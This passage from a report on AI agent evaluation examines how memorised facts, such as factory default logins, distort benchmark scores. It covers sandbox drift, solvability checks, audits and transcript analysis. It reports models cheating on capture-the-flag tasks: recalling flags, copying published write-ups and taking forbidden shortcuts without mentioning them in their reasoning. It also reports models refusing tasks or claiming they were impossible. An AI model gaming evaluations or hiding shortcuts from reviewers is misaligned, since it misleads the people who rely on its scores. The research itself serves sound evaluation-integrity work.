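In the same study, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the code worked without the marks in the first version of their paper. When they removed the extra text for the later version, far more of the June programs passed. On 467 visual puzzles, GPT-4 improved by about two points overall but failed some that it had solved in March.

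### What one changed result can show

If a model fails the device administration task but passes after the evaluator rewrites the prompt, this is good evidence that it had already stored the password, provided that the new wording gives no clue to the password and the password is hard to guess. If the model instead passes with the old wording and fails with the new one, it has not forgotten anything, since its parameters are the same. This result is weaker evidence because the model may have either failed to recall the password or misread the instructions.

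Agents usually run with some random variation, so the evaluator first has to rule out chance. If a model passes a task with probability *p*, two identical runs will give different results with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 50% when *p* is 0.5 and 32% when *p* is 0.8. A single pass under one wording and a single fail under another are therefore weak evidence that the wording matters. With eight runs of each, six passes under one wording and two under the other could still easily be luck, because a difference that large would occur about 13% of the time if the wording made no difference. Seven passes against one would occur only about 1% of the time, so that difference probably isn't luck.

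Getting the same result under every wording does not show what caused it. A model that always fails may not have stored the password, may be unable to recall it under any of those wordings, or may lack the skill to administer the device. Consistent success could still depend on remembering the password, because rewording the prompt does not change the login that the device accepts.

A change in score is harder to interpret when it follows a new model version than when it follows a new wording, because the developer may have changed the stored facts, the ease of recall, the skills and the style of answering all at once. The model may also have become less willing to answer. GPT-4 gave direct answers to 21% of 100 sensitive questions in March 2023 and to 5% in June, according to Chen and colleagues. A version that recalls a device's factory password but declines to try it scores zero, as does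 a version that has never seen the password.

The evaluator can narrow down the cause of a drop in score by running both versions with the login in the prompt. If the old and new versions then do equally well, the drop on the original task probably comes from getting or using the login rather than from the administration work. The evaluator can also ask each version directly for the product's factory login, but only a right answer is informative. A wrong one may mean that the model never stored the login, or that it would have produced it in response to the text of the manual or after more reasoning.

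## How the same task behaves on different machines

A password that a model has memorised can stop working even if the model and the prompt stay the same. Evaluators usually build a sandbox from an *image*, a file that holds a complete copy of a system's software, and manufacturers replace old images with new ones. Two groups that follow the same build instructions a year apart may therefore get devices that accept different logins.

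### One task on three machines

Suppose three evaluators run the device administration task, whose prompt doesn't give the login, with the same model and scorer but on different machines:

- The *old machine* runs an old image and accepts the factory login.
- The *unconfigured machine* runs a new image that has no factory login. The owner is supposed to choose a username and password when the device first starts, but the evaluator's build script dates from the old image and skips this step. The device has no account, so it refuses everyone.
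- The *custom machine* runs the new image with a username and password that its builder chose.

The table shows the expected pass rates under the invented figures from earlier: a 78% chance of recalling the factory login, a 25% chance of getting a login another way if recall fails, and a 72% chance of completing the rest of the task.

| Machine | Pass rate when the model recalls the factory login | Pass rate when it does not | Overall pass rate | Reference solution that types the factory login |
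|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.60 | passes |
| Unconfigured | 0 | 0 | 0 | fails |
| Custom | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | fails |

The figure of 0.18 for the custom machine applies only if the builder's login is as easy to find or guess as the factory one. If the builder's login were random and no file on the workstation contained it, the pass rate would be close to zero. The result for the unconfigured machine also depends on the device. Some devices let the first person who connects choose the password, and a model could pass on these by choosing one, without remembering anything.

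The locked-out runs look much the same on all three machines, with a few refused passwords followed by a wrong answer. Login programs commonly give the same reply to a wrong username as to a wrong password, so that intruders can't tell which was wrong. A login that worked until the manufacturer withdrew it also gets that reply.

People run into the same problem. In the forum post *Fresh install on rpi3 after problems*, the poster had reinstalled satellite-tracking software on a Raspberry Pi, a small, inexpensive computer, and tried to log in with the old default username and password. The computer displayed a notice that remote login might not work until somebody set up a valid user. It then refused the password three times, and the owner asked the forum for ideas. Without the notice, the log would have contained only three refused passwords.

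### Factory logins that no longer work

Raspberry Pi (2022) announced the change behind that post in April 2022. Until then, every installation of its operating system had a user called "pi", and the usual password was "raspberry". With new images, the owner must create a user at first start or configure one in advance.

All three machines in the example therefore have real counterparts. A fourth case is possible because an owner can dismiss a warning and still enter the old username and password on a new image. Existing installations kept their "pi" user after an update. An evaluator who knows only a device's operating system version can't be sure which login it accepts.

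The company expected some problems with software and documentation that assumed the old user. One reader commented, "RIP all my youtube tutorials". Old tutorials tend to stay online. If models favour the version of a fact that more documents support, as work by Pan and colleagues suggests, they could keep recalling the old login for years.

A model may correctly recall a default login for Kali Linux, an operating system for security testers, and still be unable to log in to the machine it is given, because the defaults vary by release and image. The 2020.1 release changed the username and password from "root" and "toor" to "kali" and "kali", but images for ARM processors still ran as root (Kali Linux, 2020). According to Kali Linux's *Kali's Default Credentials*, live and ready-made images generally use the new pair, images for the virtual-machine tool Vagrant use "vagrant" for both, and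 cloud images use a cryptographic key instead of a password.

Since 29 April 2024, the UK has banned universal default and easily guessable passwords on consumer products that connect to the internet or a network, according to the government's guidance page, *Regulations*. The legal text, *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023), requires each password to be unique to the individual product or defined by its user. Manufacturers can't number the unique passwords in sequence or derive them from public information, and they can derive them from serial numbers only with an accepted method of encryption or hashing. A model can't have learned such a password from public manuals, so it has effectively no chance of recalling it.

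The ban exempts medical devices, smart meters and most desktop and laptop computers. The password rule also applies only once a product has left its factory default state, which seems to allow a shared initial password that the owner must replace during set-up. Many older devices presumably still accept their factory logins.

A task built on an old image can therefore still represent real devices, but it will represent fewer of them over time. This matters most for tests of hacking ability. Getting into the old machine by recalling the password is no evidence that a model could get into a newly sold product that complies with the rules.

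### What a reference solution can and cannot detect

The usual safeguard against a broken machine is to run the task's reference solution on it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Cyber* announces an extension of the Inspect software for security evaluations and lists checking that tasks can be solved among the best practices the extension promotes. According to the institute's *Configuration Validation*, the software runs the task's solution script in the sandbox and passes the result to the normal scorer, without calling a model. Any score below perfect suggests a fault in the set-up.

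The institute reports that a change in Kali Linux once made many evaluations that used it impossible to solve. Developers who ran their solutions automatically as part of routine software checks would have noticed sooner than those who waited until they ran the evaluations. The institute does not say what the change was, and it may have had nothing to do with logins.

In the device example, this check would catch the fault on the unconfigured machine and the changed password on the custom machine, but the solution would still pass on the old machine.

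If the check fails, the builder of the custom machine will probably replace the factory password in the solution script with the new one. The solution then passes, but the model's pass rate stays at 0.18. The check shows that someone who knows the login can complete the task, but not how a solver would learn it.

The institute advises authors to keep their scripts realistic by avoiding privileged knowledge of the evaluation. Bercovich suggests checking for such knowledge by looking at how the solution starts. A good solution runs commands that reveal what is wrong before fixing it, whereas one that goes straight to the answer may rest on unfair assumptions. In his example, a task involves processing invoices that contain typing errors. The author may think the task is fair because the solution corrects every error, but the author also chose the errors and could just as easily have chosen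 some that this method would miss.

A realistic solution to the document-search version of the device task would be to search the workstation, open the handover note and use the login in it. Nobody could write such a solution for the administration version, because no file contains the login. An author who tried would discover that the task depends on a memorised fact.

This is a useful test, but it relies on the author's honesty and judgement. An author can write a script that opens the right file immediately and label that step a search. An author who has typed the same factory password for years may also assume it is common knowledge. Bercovich writes from his experience as a reviewer and doesn't estimate how many tasks have this fault.

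### What maintainers find when they check again

Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks, although the benchmark had gone through human review, automated review and attempts to cheat before its release. In 43% of the defective tasks, something outside the benchmark had changed since its release, such as a software package, a public programming interface or a web page. They call this *task drift*. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) lists nine tasks in the same benchmark that needed repairs because their software dependencies had changed.

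Buchanan and colleagues used AI auditors to look for defects, but the cheaper auditors often disagreed about which tasks had drifted. Agreement was 0.21 to 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They therefore relied on rerunning the reference solutions, which detects drift that breaks the solution or its scoring. Rerunning would miss a change that made the task harder for a model but didn't affect the reference solution.

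The version number may not reveal a change of login either. Since version 4.0, Terminal-Bench has used version numbers to show whether old results are still valid. Changes to what the agent faces require new runs, changes to the scorer require only rescoring old runs, and minor changes such as better documentation require neither. A new login would clearly require new runs, but if the supplier of an image changes the login, the version number stays the same because nobody has edited the benchmark.

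The maintainers count "pinning" a dependency (fixing it to one version) as a minor change that leaves old results valid. That is reasonable if they pin the version the earlier runs used. If the login has already changed, the old and new results come from different tasks.

Some repairs concern logins. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit real security flaws in web applications. *CVE-Bench v2.0* (Zhu, Kellermann and Kang) reports that two of its tasks had counted a failed login attempt as a success, and that a third had let attackers open the administrator's page without a username or password. An agent could pass these tasks without the intended skill or a remembered password, so a wrongful pass on a login task does not by itself show that a model has memorised the login.

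The same update removed fixed secrets from the benchmark in case they entered the training data of new models. The software now generates new secrets from a configurable starting value, or seed, each time the environment starts. This prevents models from using a memorised secret as a shortcut, as long as evaluators don't all keep using the same published seed. The post gives no separate figures for how these repairs affected scores.

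### Changing one assumption about the machine

No published study appears to isolate the effect of changed default logins on language models' scores. In the nearest controlled experiment, *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) changed other features of a machine. They started with runs in which a model had solved a command-line task. They then identified something about the machine that the solution relied on and changed it without telling the model. For instance, they might make a folder read-only when the solution needed to write to it. The instruction and the scorer stayed the same.

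An altered task qualified only if the original reference solution failed on it, an adapted solution succeeded, and GPT-5.5 solved it at least once. The first requirement reverses the usual solvability check, because if the original solution still worked, the change would not have affected anything that solution needed.

The average pass rate across seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on one set of tasks, from 63.6% to 37.6% on another, and from 56.2% to 39.8% on tasks from Terminal-Bench 2. Every model did worse on all three sets. These drops don't show how much scores vary between ordinary machines, because the researchers chose changes that would defeat a strategy known to work.

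In another condition, the prompt stated what had changed but not how to deal with it. This recovered a substantial part of the loss, so the models could often adapt but had not worked out what was wrong. If the login has changed, however, the model still needs the new password, though telling it that the factory password no longer works may stop it from wasting attempts.

An outdated memory can also be worse than none. *Experience Rot* (2026) compared agents with experience of an earlier version of a service to agents with none. When the documentation was incomplete, the inexperienced agents succeeded in 63% of tasks and those with outdated experience in 23%. Complete documentation raised the inexperienced agents' success rate to between 88% and 100%, but agents with outdated experience still reached only 26–49%.

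The agents in this study drew on experience from their own earlier work rather than from training, so the result is only an analogy for memorised facts. The service also accepted the outdated requests, and the agents told users that the work was done. By contrast, a device that rejects an old password gives the model a reason to try something else.

### Differences that have nothing to do with memory

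The same model can score differently on two machines for many other reasons. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes several that look just like a lack of skill. One cloud provider's content filter may block a prompt that another provider accepts. A strict harness may reject a command because of a misplaced comma, while a more lenient one corrects the mistake.

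Some argue that evaluators who want to compare models should hold the harness and the environment fixed. Every evaluator would then use the same login, but a model's dependence on memorised facts could be harder to detect. If everyone used the old machine, which accepts the factory login, models that recall that login would keep their advantage, and there would be no second machine on which to see it disappear.

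Computing resources have a smaller effect. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested the same Claude model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. Compared with strict enforcement of resource limits, removing them raised the success rate by 6 percentage points and cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 0.5%. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points.

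The errors explain only part of the gain on Terminal-Bench. Up to about three times the specified resources, fewer runs crashed but scores did not clearly improve, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the extra resources let the model use methods that had been impossible with less.

In one task from that study, success can depend on both the machine's memory and what the language model learned in training. The task is to fit a statistical model. Some language models begin by installing a large set of standard Python tools, and a machine with little memory runs out during the installation. Others avoid the problem by writing the necessary mathematics themselves. The habit of installing the tools presumably comes from training. Like a remembered password, it works on one machine and fails on another, but it is a preferred method rather than a fact, and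 adding memory to the machine solves the problem.

Estimates of the harness's effect vary widely. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites scores of 45.9% and 55.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same benchmark in two harnesses. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found differences of 0 to 8 points for the same model, and only the largest was clearly distinguishable from zero. But the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, which would matter a great deal under a tight token limit.

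Time limits may account for some of the larger gaps. When Buchanan and colleagues gave agents more time, a 20-point gap between harnesses closed for GPT-5.4, and a 30-point gap shrank to 5 points for GPT-5.4 mini. The models could evidently do the tasks on the slower harnesses but needed more time.

Scores also vary by chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they used.

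A changed login could easily go unnoticed among these effects. Suppose two tasks in a suite of 89 need the factory login, and an evaluator moves from the old machine to the custom one. The expected pass rate on each task falls by 42 points, but the suite's score falls by only about 0.9 points, less than the variation Bjarnason and colleagues found between single runs. The evaluator would have to run those two tasks many times on both machines to see the difference.

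The evaluator can check whether the login is responsible by repeating those runs with each machine's correct login in the prompt. This won't work on the unconfigured machine because it has no valid login, but the reference solution's failure there already suggests a fault in the set-up.

Giving the model more time is a less reliable test. A model that wasted ten minutes on the factory password could use the extra time to find the new one, so a higher score would not necessarily show that the old limit was the problem.

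## What records of agent runs reveal

An evaluator who suspects that a score depends on a memorised fact can start with the transcripts, which already exist and are easy to search. They often show where the model got a value it used. But an evaluator can draw only limited conclusions from these runs because nobody varied the fact in them.

### A value with no visible source

In the document-search version of the device task, the model is meant to open the handover note before it logs in. If its first command instead connects to the device with the right username and password, the transcript is evidence of recall, because no earlier step could have revealed them.

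If an agent uses a value that appears nowhere earlier in the transcript, that is only a clue that the model memorised it. The model may have guessed the value, which is plausible if it is a password like "admin" but not if it is a long random string. It may also have worked the value out from something it had seen, or read it in text that the transcript leaves out. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent's instructions can come from the benchmark, the harness and the model provider, so it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw.

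A model's written reasoning may not show whether it recalled a fact. If the model writes that this make of device ships with a certain password, that is good evidence of recall, but the absence of such a statement is only weak evidence against it. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that when models took forbidden shortcuts in security tasks, their reasoning often did not mention the shortcut. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for these actions, because it adjusts how much it writes. The institute did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Asking the models afterwards was also unreliable. A model has even less occasion to mention remembering a password, because remembering takes no separate action.

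A skipped step can also wrongly suggest memorisation. *Favia* (2026) tests agents that decide whether a change to a program fixes a known security flaw. The agent is supposed to look up the flaw's public description first, so the researchers treated a verdict without this lookup as a possible sign of memorisation. On a realistic dataset, they counted 2,958 such cases for a Llama model and 61 for a Gemma model. When they read these runs, they found that many involved changes only to documentation or obviously irrelevant code, which the agent could dismiss without knowing anything about the flaw.

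### Tracing flags to their origin

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* applies this kind of analysis to 1,435 attempts by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 240 challenges from four published collections of capture-the-flag tasks. Each attempt could cost at most $3. The researchers excluded 47 attempts that they could not evaluate and found a correct flag in 1,056 of the rest.

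The researchers put each run's actions in chronological order and looked for two events. The first is the flag's earliest appearance, which software can find by searching for the string. The second is the first step that genuinely attacks the target, which takes judgement to identify. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.6 Sol, identified this step separately, without a reference solution. A run counted as a genuine solve if the flag came from the target after an attack. If the flag appeared only in the agent's reasoning, people reviewed the run and decided where the flag came from.

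The table shows the results under Claude's judgements. The counts of 770 and 8 follow from the study's other figures.

| Origin of the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Target, after an attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked out in the agent's reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| Exposed, with no attack needed | 151 | 14.3% |
| Recalled from training | 9 | 0.9% |
| Looked up in an outside source | 8 | 0.8% |
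| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The last four rows contain the passes that agents did not earn, 16.2% of the total. The share ranged from 8.6% on CTFTiny, a small collection, to 31.0% on Cybench. Most of these flags were exposed where agents could find them, and agents recalled very few from memory.

Of the 127 flags that appeared only in reasoning, 118 did not come from memory, so the lack of a visible source can be weak evidence of recall. How weak depends on the type of task. Some challenges, such as decoding a message, give the agent everything it needs to work out the flag by reasoning alone. An agent cannot deduce a factory password from a product number, so a correct password with no visible source is much stronger evidence of recall.

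To check the automatic judgements, security researchers re-judged 92 runs without seeing the verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the genuine solves and 86.7% of the exposed flags. If the researchers were right and would disagree at the same rates across all the runs, about 50 genuine solves would no longer count as genuine, and about 20 exposed flags would be reclassified as genuine solves. The unearned share would then be about 19%, which is only a small change.

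A stricter rule, which credits only flags obtained by an observed attack, lowered each model's score by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points and changed the ranking. But the rule also denies credit to agents that correctly worked out a flag.

The count of nine recalled flags is a poor measure of how often memory helped, because it covers only recall of the flag itself. If an agent remembered how someone solved a published challenge, carried out the same attack and read the flag from the target, the run would count as a genuine solve. A run would also count as genuine if the agent logged in with a remembered factory password and did the rest of the task properly.

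The study describes two unearned passes in detail, and in both the agent could not reach the target. In the DeepSeek run described earlier, the agent called the challenge "well-known" and produced the flag. In the other run, Claude Opus 4.8 found the competition organisers' public write-up of a Cybench challenge and took the flag from it. These passes were easy to recognise because no agent could have earned the flag over a broken connection. Such passes may be harder to recognise on a working machine, because an agent that remembers the flag may still carry out the steps of an attack.

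The researchers found no easy way to do this analysis. A keyword check of the command that first produced the flag raised an alarm for 28.2% of flags obtained by an attack and 29.0% of unearned ones, so it was almost no help in telling them apart. The same command can be a legitimate piece of analysis in one run and expose the answer in another.

Among the 196 challenges that at least one model solved, 33.2% had both earned and unearned passes, even with credit for flags worked out in reasoning. No single label of sound or unsound would fit every run of those challenges. Evaluators therefore can't clear a task for all models by reading one model's transcripts, because the next model may solve it differently.

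### Guesses and lookups

A correct flag is unlikely to be a lucky guess. CAISI searched its old Cybench transcripts for cases where a model tried to guess the flag from words in the challenge. All 14 models, of which GPT-5 was among the newest, did this on at least one task, and some did it in most of their attempts, but none succeeded. A recalled flag would probably have looked like a successful guess, so this is also some evidence that these models weren't reciting Cybench flags. The finding doesn't apply to logins, because a factory password may be a common word that a model could guess.

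To find cheating, CAISI had three language models read each transcript along with a list of known forms of cheating and the task's intended solution (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025). The published results include only cases in which the models' average confidence was at least 5 out of 10, and people confirmed the successful ones. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, supplying the intended solution made the models considerably more reliable because capture-the-flag tasks hide flags in so many ways.

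This method detects lookups during the test much better than training contamination, because lookups leave a trace in the transcript. CAISI treats training contamination as a separate problem. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman report that at least 0.3% of Cybench runs were solved by lookup. They sort the cheating they found into improper access to solutions and exploiting the scorer. Recall from training fits neither category, so their figures don't measure how often it occurred.

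CAISI also found that someone had accidentally left a Cybench solution string in a configuration file that agents could open. An evaluator who saw only the submitted flag might have concluded that the model had memorised it.

### Old tasks and live competitions

If a model remembers published challenges, it should do worse on unpublished ones. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, entered agents in five live competitions in 2025 and ran the same agents on 180 tasks from NYU CTF Bench, which reuses challenges from 2017 to 2023. They combined three models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with two harnesses and allowed three attempts per task. The agents solved an average of 14.4% of the reused tasks and 6.3% of the live ones.

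The live tasks may have been harder. CTFtime, a website that tracks these competitions, gives each event a weight based on participation, placings and votes, which players use as a rough guide to difficulty. The average weight was 39.64 for the live competitions and 31.64 for the reused ones. Lee and colleagues call the two sets broadly comparable, but on their own measure the live events were somewhat harder. Two of the live competitions, with weights of 69.35 and 55.00, account for the difference, while the other three have weights below 25. Comparing the reused tasks with tasks from those three alone would be a fairer test of memory.

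All three models did better on the reused tasks by a similar factor, between 2.2 and 2.4. We would expect this if the live tasks were harder for all of them, although the models may also have memorised similar amounts.

To isolate the effect of memory, Lee and colleagues told two of the models not to use "any pre-trained knowledge" about the reused tasks and to rely on their own reasoning. The share of tasks solved fell from 13.6% (49 of 360) to 9.7% (35 of 360). They attribute much of the fall to contamination. But if we treat the attempts as independent, a difference this large would occur by chance about 10% of the time. The instruction may also have discouraged the models from using ordinary security knowledge. Giving agents the same instruction in the live competitions would have tested this, because those tasks had no published solutions to remember.

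Lookups were easier to demonstrate. When the researchers gave one harness a web search tool and told it to search first, its success rate on the reused tasks rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. In the logs, they found 71 attempts to use published answers, 63 of which copied a flag directly.

Memory probably explains some of the gap between reused and live tasks, but these results don't show how much, and Lee and colleagues call their analysis suggestive. If recalled flags are as rare here as in the provenance study, most of memory's contribution would have to come from remembered methods, which are much harder to spot in a transcript. But that study used newer models, so the comparison is rough.

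### Failures that say little about skill

Transcripts can also expose wrongful fails. UK AISI analysed 6,390 runs, in which nine models from two unnamed developers attempted each of 71 private capture-the-flag tasks ten times. Each developer's newest model solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

Another model refused the task in about 30% of its attempts. In those transcripts, 95% of its messages were variations of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually typed the refusal into the tool for submitting flags, and the harness treated it as a wrong flag. The model called that tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Its pass rate therefore doesn't measure whether it could have succeeded in the attempts it refused.

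Other models gave up partway. On ten tasks that no model solved, three models wrote in 20–60% of their messages that the task was impossible with the information provided, asked for more information or told the user what to do. UK AISI counts this as a soft refusal. If the task is missing a prerequisite fact, though, the model would be right to say it needs more information. A model that asks for a password because it can't log in to the device looks much like one that has given up too early. An evaluator can tell them apart only by checking whether the password was available anywhere.

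Every transcript contained at least two messages from the model, so no model submitted the right flag immediately. This is weak evidence about recall, because the tasks are private and the models had little chance to memorise the flags. They could also still have used remembered facts while working on the tasks.

The models in this study date from February 2024 to May 2025, and the two newest almost never gave up in these ways. The automatic scan covered only some of the runs, and it checked the models' comments but not their commands or hidden reasoning. UK AISI does not know how many more tasks the models would have solved if they had not refused.

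Kirgis and colleagues found a larger distortion in the airline tasks of the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. They began with tasks that almost no agent passed and tasks that more capable agents failed more often than weaker ones. They then used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to compare failed runs with the airline's policy and the answer key, and checked each task by hand. They judged 25 of the 50 tasks to be flawed. Nine had answer keys that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

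The researchers scored 13 models by the share of tasks each solved in all five attempts. The average was 20.8% on the full set and 40.0% without the flawed tasks. Removing tasks partly because models fail them will raise a score even if the tasks are sound, so this result depends on the accuracy of the manual checks. A team at Amazon had checked the same tasks and reached the same verdict on 41 of the 50. Removing only the 20 tasks that both teams considered flawed would still raise the average to about 34%. The AI reviewers were less selective. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, and the manual check overturned 12 and nine of those flags, respectively.

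None of the flaws involved a memorised fact, but a model without the device's login fails in a similar way. It acts sensibly, but the task doesn't give it what it needs.

### What to read in one run and what to change

An evaluator can see from a single run of the device task whether the device accepted the login, whether the model had opened the handover note by then, and whether the number it submitted appeared in the settings. This is often enough to decide what the run shows about the model's skills. If the model failed after the device refused five passwords, the run is no evidence about its skill in administration. A pass is no evidence about skill in searching documents if the model never opened the note. The evaluator can discount both runs without knowing whether the model remembered the password or guessed it.

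The transcript doesn't show whether a model that opened the note could have logged in from memory, or whether one that logged in from memory would have found the note if it had needed to. Kirgis and colleagues advise against drawing causal conclusions from logs without an experiment. They cite a case in which researchers at Transluce, which makes tools for reading transcripts, reran a security evaluation after installing missing Python packages, and performance rose by 10%.

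Transcripts are most useful for detecting recall when the evaluator has changed the fact. Suppose a device's factory password is hard to guess, the owner has replaced it, and no file or message contains the old one. If the model tries the old password, the attempt will fail, but the model almost certainly learned that password in training.

The share of runs in which this happens gives a direct estimate of *k*, the chance of recall. If *k* is 0.78, as in the earlier example, 100 runs would give a standard error of about 0.04, compared with 0.11 for the estimate based on pass rates in three conditions. The direct estimate will be too low if the model sometimes finds the new password first or declines to try the one it remembers. It also measures only how often the model recalls the password. The evaluator still has to compare pass rates when the login is unchanged, supplied or replaced to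 find out how much the score depends on recall.

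## Writing and reporting tasks so that the dependence is visible

Task authors can save evaluators much of this investigation by writing down what a solver needs to know. Several organisations publish advice on writing tasks. Most of it is based on experience, but researchers have measured how well automated audits find faulty tasks.

### What METR and UK AISI ask for

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents for dangerous capabilities, used to pay outsiders to write tasks. It has paused that programme indefinitely, but its guide for authors is still online. According to METR's *Desiderata*, tasks should test whether agents can solve problems, "not how much they memorized from their training data". Ideally, nobody has published the solution or is likely to, and the training data contains nothing very close to it. METR welcomes evidence that a current model has not memorised a task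 but doesn't consider it enough, because later models may memorise more.

The device task would pass this test, because nobody has published its solution and the factory login is only one part of it. Some of METR's other requirements are more relevant to the problem. Tasks shouldn't be difficult for incidental reasons, and their bottlenecks should vary. If every task were blocked on authentication, for example, a small improvement in the agent could cause a sudden jump in its scores. The earlier suite has this fault, because ten items share one login.

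METR also wants a task's difficulty to stay stable. *Bounty*, an older post that METR has marked as out of date since March 2024, called this "static difficulty". The current guide keeps the idea and warns that a task may become easier if someone posts a solution or releases a library that does the work in one call. It suggests giving agents a local copy of any documentation they need instead of general internet access. With a copy of the manual on the workstation, a solver could look up the factory login as a human administrator would.

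METR's *Quality Assurance* normally requires a trial run by someone other than the author. The tester should be skilled in the field, know nothing about the task beyond the prompt, and have the same resources as an agent. If the prompt leaves out the device's factory password, a tester who couldn't log in would expose the omission. But an experienced network engineer might type the password from memory and never notice that it was missing from the prompt. METR also encourages testers to use AI tools, so a tester might get the password from a chatbot that has memorised it. Testers have to record which tools they used, but this would reveal the problem only if they also recorded what they asked.

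UK AISI's rules have a similar gap. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* (Black, Arbeid and colleagues) requires test authors to show that a person or a frontier model can complete at least one sample of a test. A model that recalls the login would satisfy this. The standard only recommends fixing the versions of any software the test depends on. Its most relevant advice, to measure one capability at a time and ask an expert how they would do the task, is also only a recommendation. An expert would probably say they'd look up the login in the manual, which would show the test author what the sandbox lacks.

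All this seems sensible, but neither METR nor Black and colleagues offer experimental evidence that following it makes scores more valid.

### What automated audits find

In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave language models each task's instructions, reference solution, scoring script and environment and asked them to find inconsistencies. In one task, the instructions named one data file while the reference solution read another. That task came from a benchmark of 102 scientific data-analysis tasks that experts had already reviewed several times. The audit found 12 defects in the benchmark, and its creators confirmed all of them. On 50 bioinformatics tasks, five models together found 83.3% of the issues that human experts had identified independently. An audit of that size costs less than $15.

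Tu and colleagues attribute many such defects to the "curse of knowledge", in which authors who know the solution assume that their choices are obvious. For example, an author who has typed the same factory password for years might assume that others would know it too.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger audit, covering 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The auditor, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7, reported major issues in 25.7% of the tasks. People who checked 56 of the major findings fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. The auditor also misses defects. On Terminal-Bench 2, a version that could read transcripts found 14 of 21 issues that the maintainers had fixed independently. The true share of faulty tasks could therefore be lower or higher than 25.7%.

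The audit's scoring rules make it likely to overlook memorised facts. The auditor estimates whether most of five hypothetical experienced developers in the field, given only the prompt, could produce a solution that passes. If standard knowledge in the field fills a gap without deliberate effort, the auditor reports no issue. It could easily approve the device task on the grounds that network engineers know common factory logins. This is a reasonable test of whether a task is fair to experts, but it does not show whether every model knows the login. The auditing model may also have memorised the login and so fail to notice that the prompt omits it.

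Buchanan and colleagues tried their own audit on 34 tasks from another collection that was still in development. It flagged 14 tasks, and reviewers confirmed defects in 12 of them. The reviewers also found defects that the audit had missed, including a wrong reference answer.

These audits classify defects mainly by location, such as the instructions, the environment or the scoring. A missing login would count as an omission from the instructions, so the totals don't show how many tasks depend on memorised facts. An evaluator could ask an auditor to list the values in the reference solution that appear nowhere in the prompt or the sandbox. A simple text search would find the factory password, but it would miss assumptions that aren't written in the solution.

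### Tracing each fact to its source

The following procedure combines this advice with the three-condition experiment. Nobody appears to have tested it as a whole, but the experiments on private conventions tested the step of supplying and withholding a fact.

The author first lists every fact that the reference solution uses and marks where a solver could learn it. For the device administration task, the list might look like this:

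| Fact used by the reference solution | Where a solver could learn it |
|---|---|
| The device's address and product number | The prompt |
| The factory username and password | Only the public manual, which the sandbox lacks |
| The command that displays the settings | The device's built-in help |
| Which setting controls how long logs are kept | Labels in the command's output |
| The number of days | The device's settings |

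The login is the obvious problem. A model may also remember the command, but choosing the right command is part of the skill this task measures, so the author can reasonably accept that.

The last row may depend on a second memorised fact. If the author left the log setting at its factory default of, say, 30 days, a locked-out model could submit that number from memory and pass. METR warns about a similar weakness in yes-or-no questions, which an agent can answer by guessing, and suggests using a randomly generated string of ten characters as the answer instead. In the device task, the author could set the device to keep logs for an unusual number of days, such as 173.

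Next, the evaluator asks the model for the login in a separate conversation, with no tools, and repeats each question several times. The evaluator could ask a plain question about the product, show the device's username prompt, or apply the storage test described earlier by quoting the manual and stopping just before the password.

It helps to ask several models for the login. If only some recall it, the task will rank the models partly by memory. If none recalls it, however the question is worded, the task may be impossible for all of them because the author left out necessary information.

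The evaluator should also read some failed runs, because the list covers only the route the author took. Bercovich recommends turning a failed agent's log into a script and stepping through it to see whether the task was hard or just unfair. From a run that tries five passwords and stops, the evaluator would quickly find the missing login.

### Choosing a remedy

A task writer can state the fact in the prompt, place it where a solver can find it, replace it with a random value, or leave the task unchanged and label it as needing recall. The table compares these remedies for the administration task, which has a pass rate of 0.60 in the invented figures used earlier. Once the manual is on the workstation, a model that neither recalls nor guesses the login is assumed to find it there 80% of the time.

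| Remedy | Realism | Expected pass rate | Comparable with old scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the login in the prompt | Like an owner briefing an administrator, but unrealistic for an intruder | 0.72 | No |
| Put the manual on the workstation | Like an office that keeps its documentation | 0.70 | No |
| Replace the login with a random one and do not supply it | Like a device whose owner has changed the password | 0.18 or lower | No |
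| Keep the login and label the item | Like an older device that still has its factory login | 0.60 | Yes, if nothing else changes |

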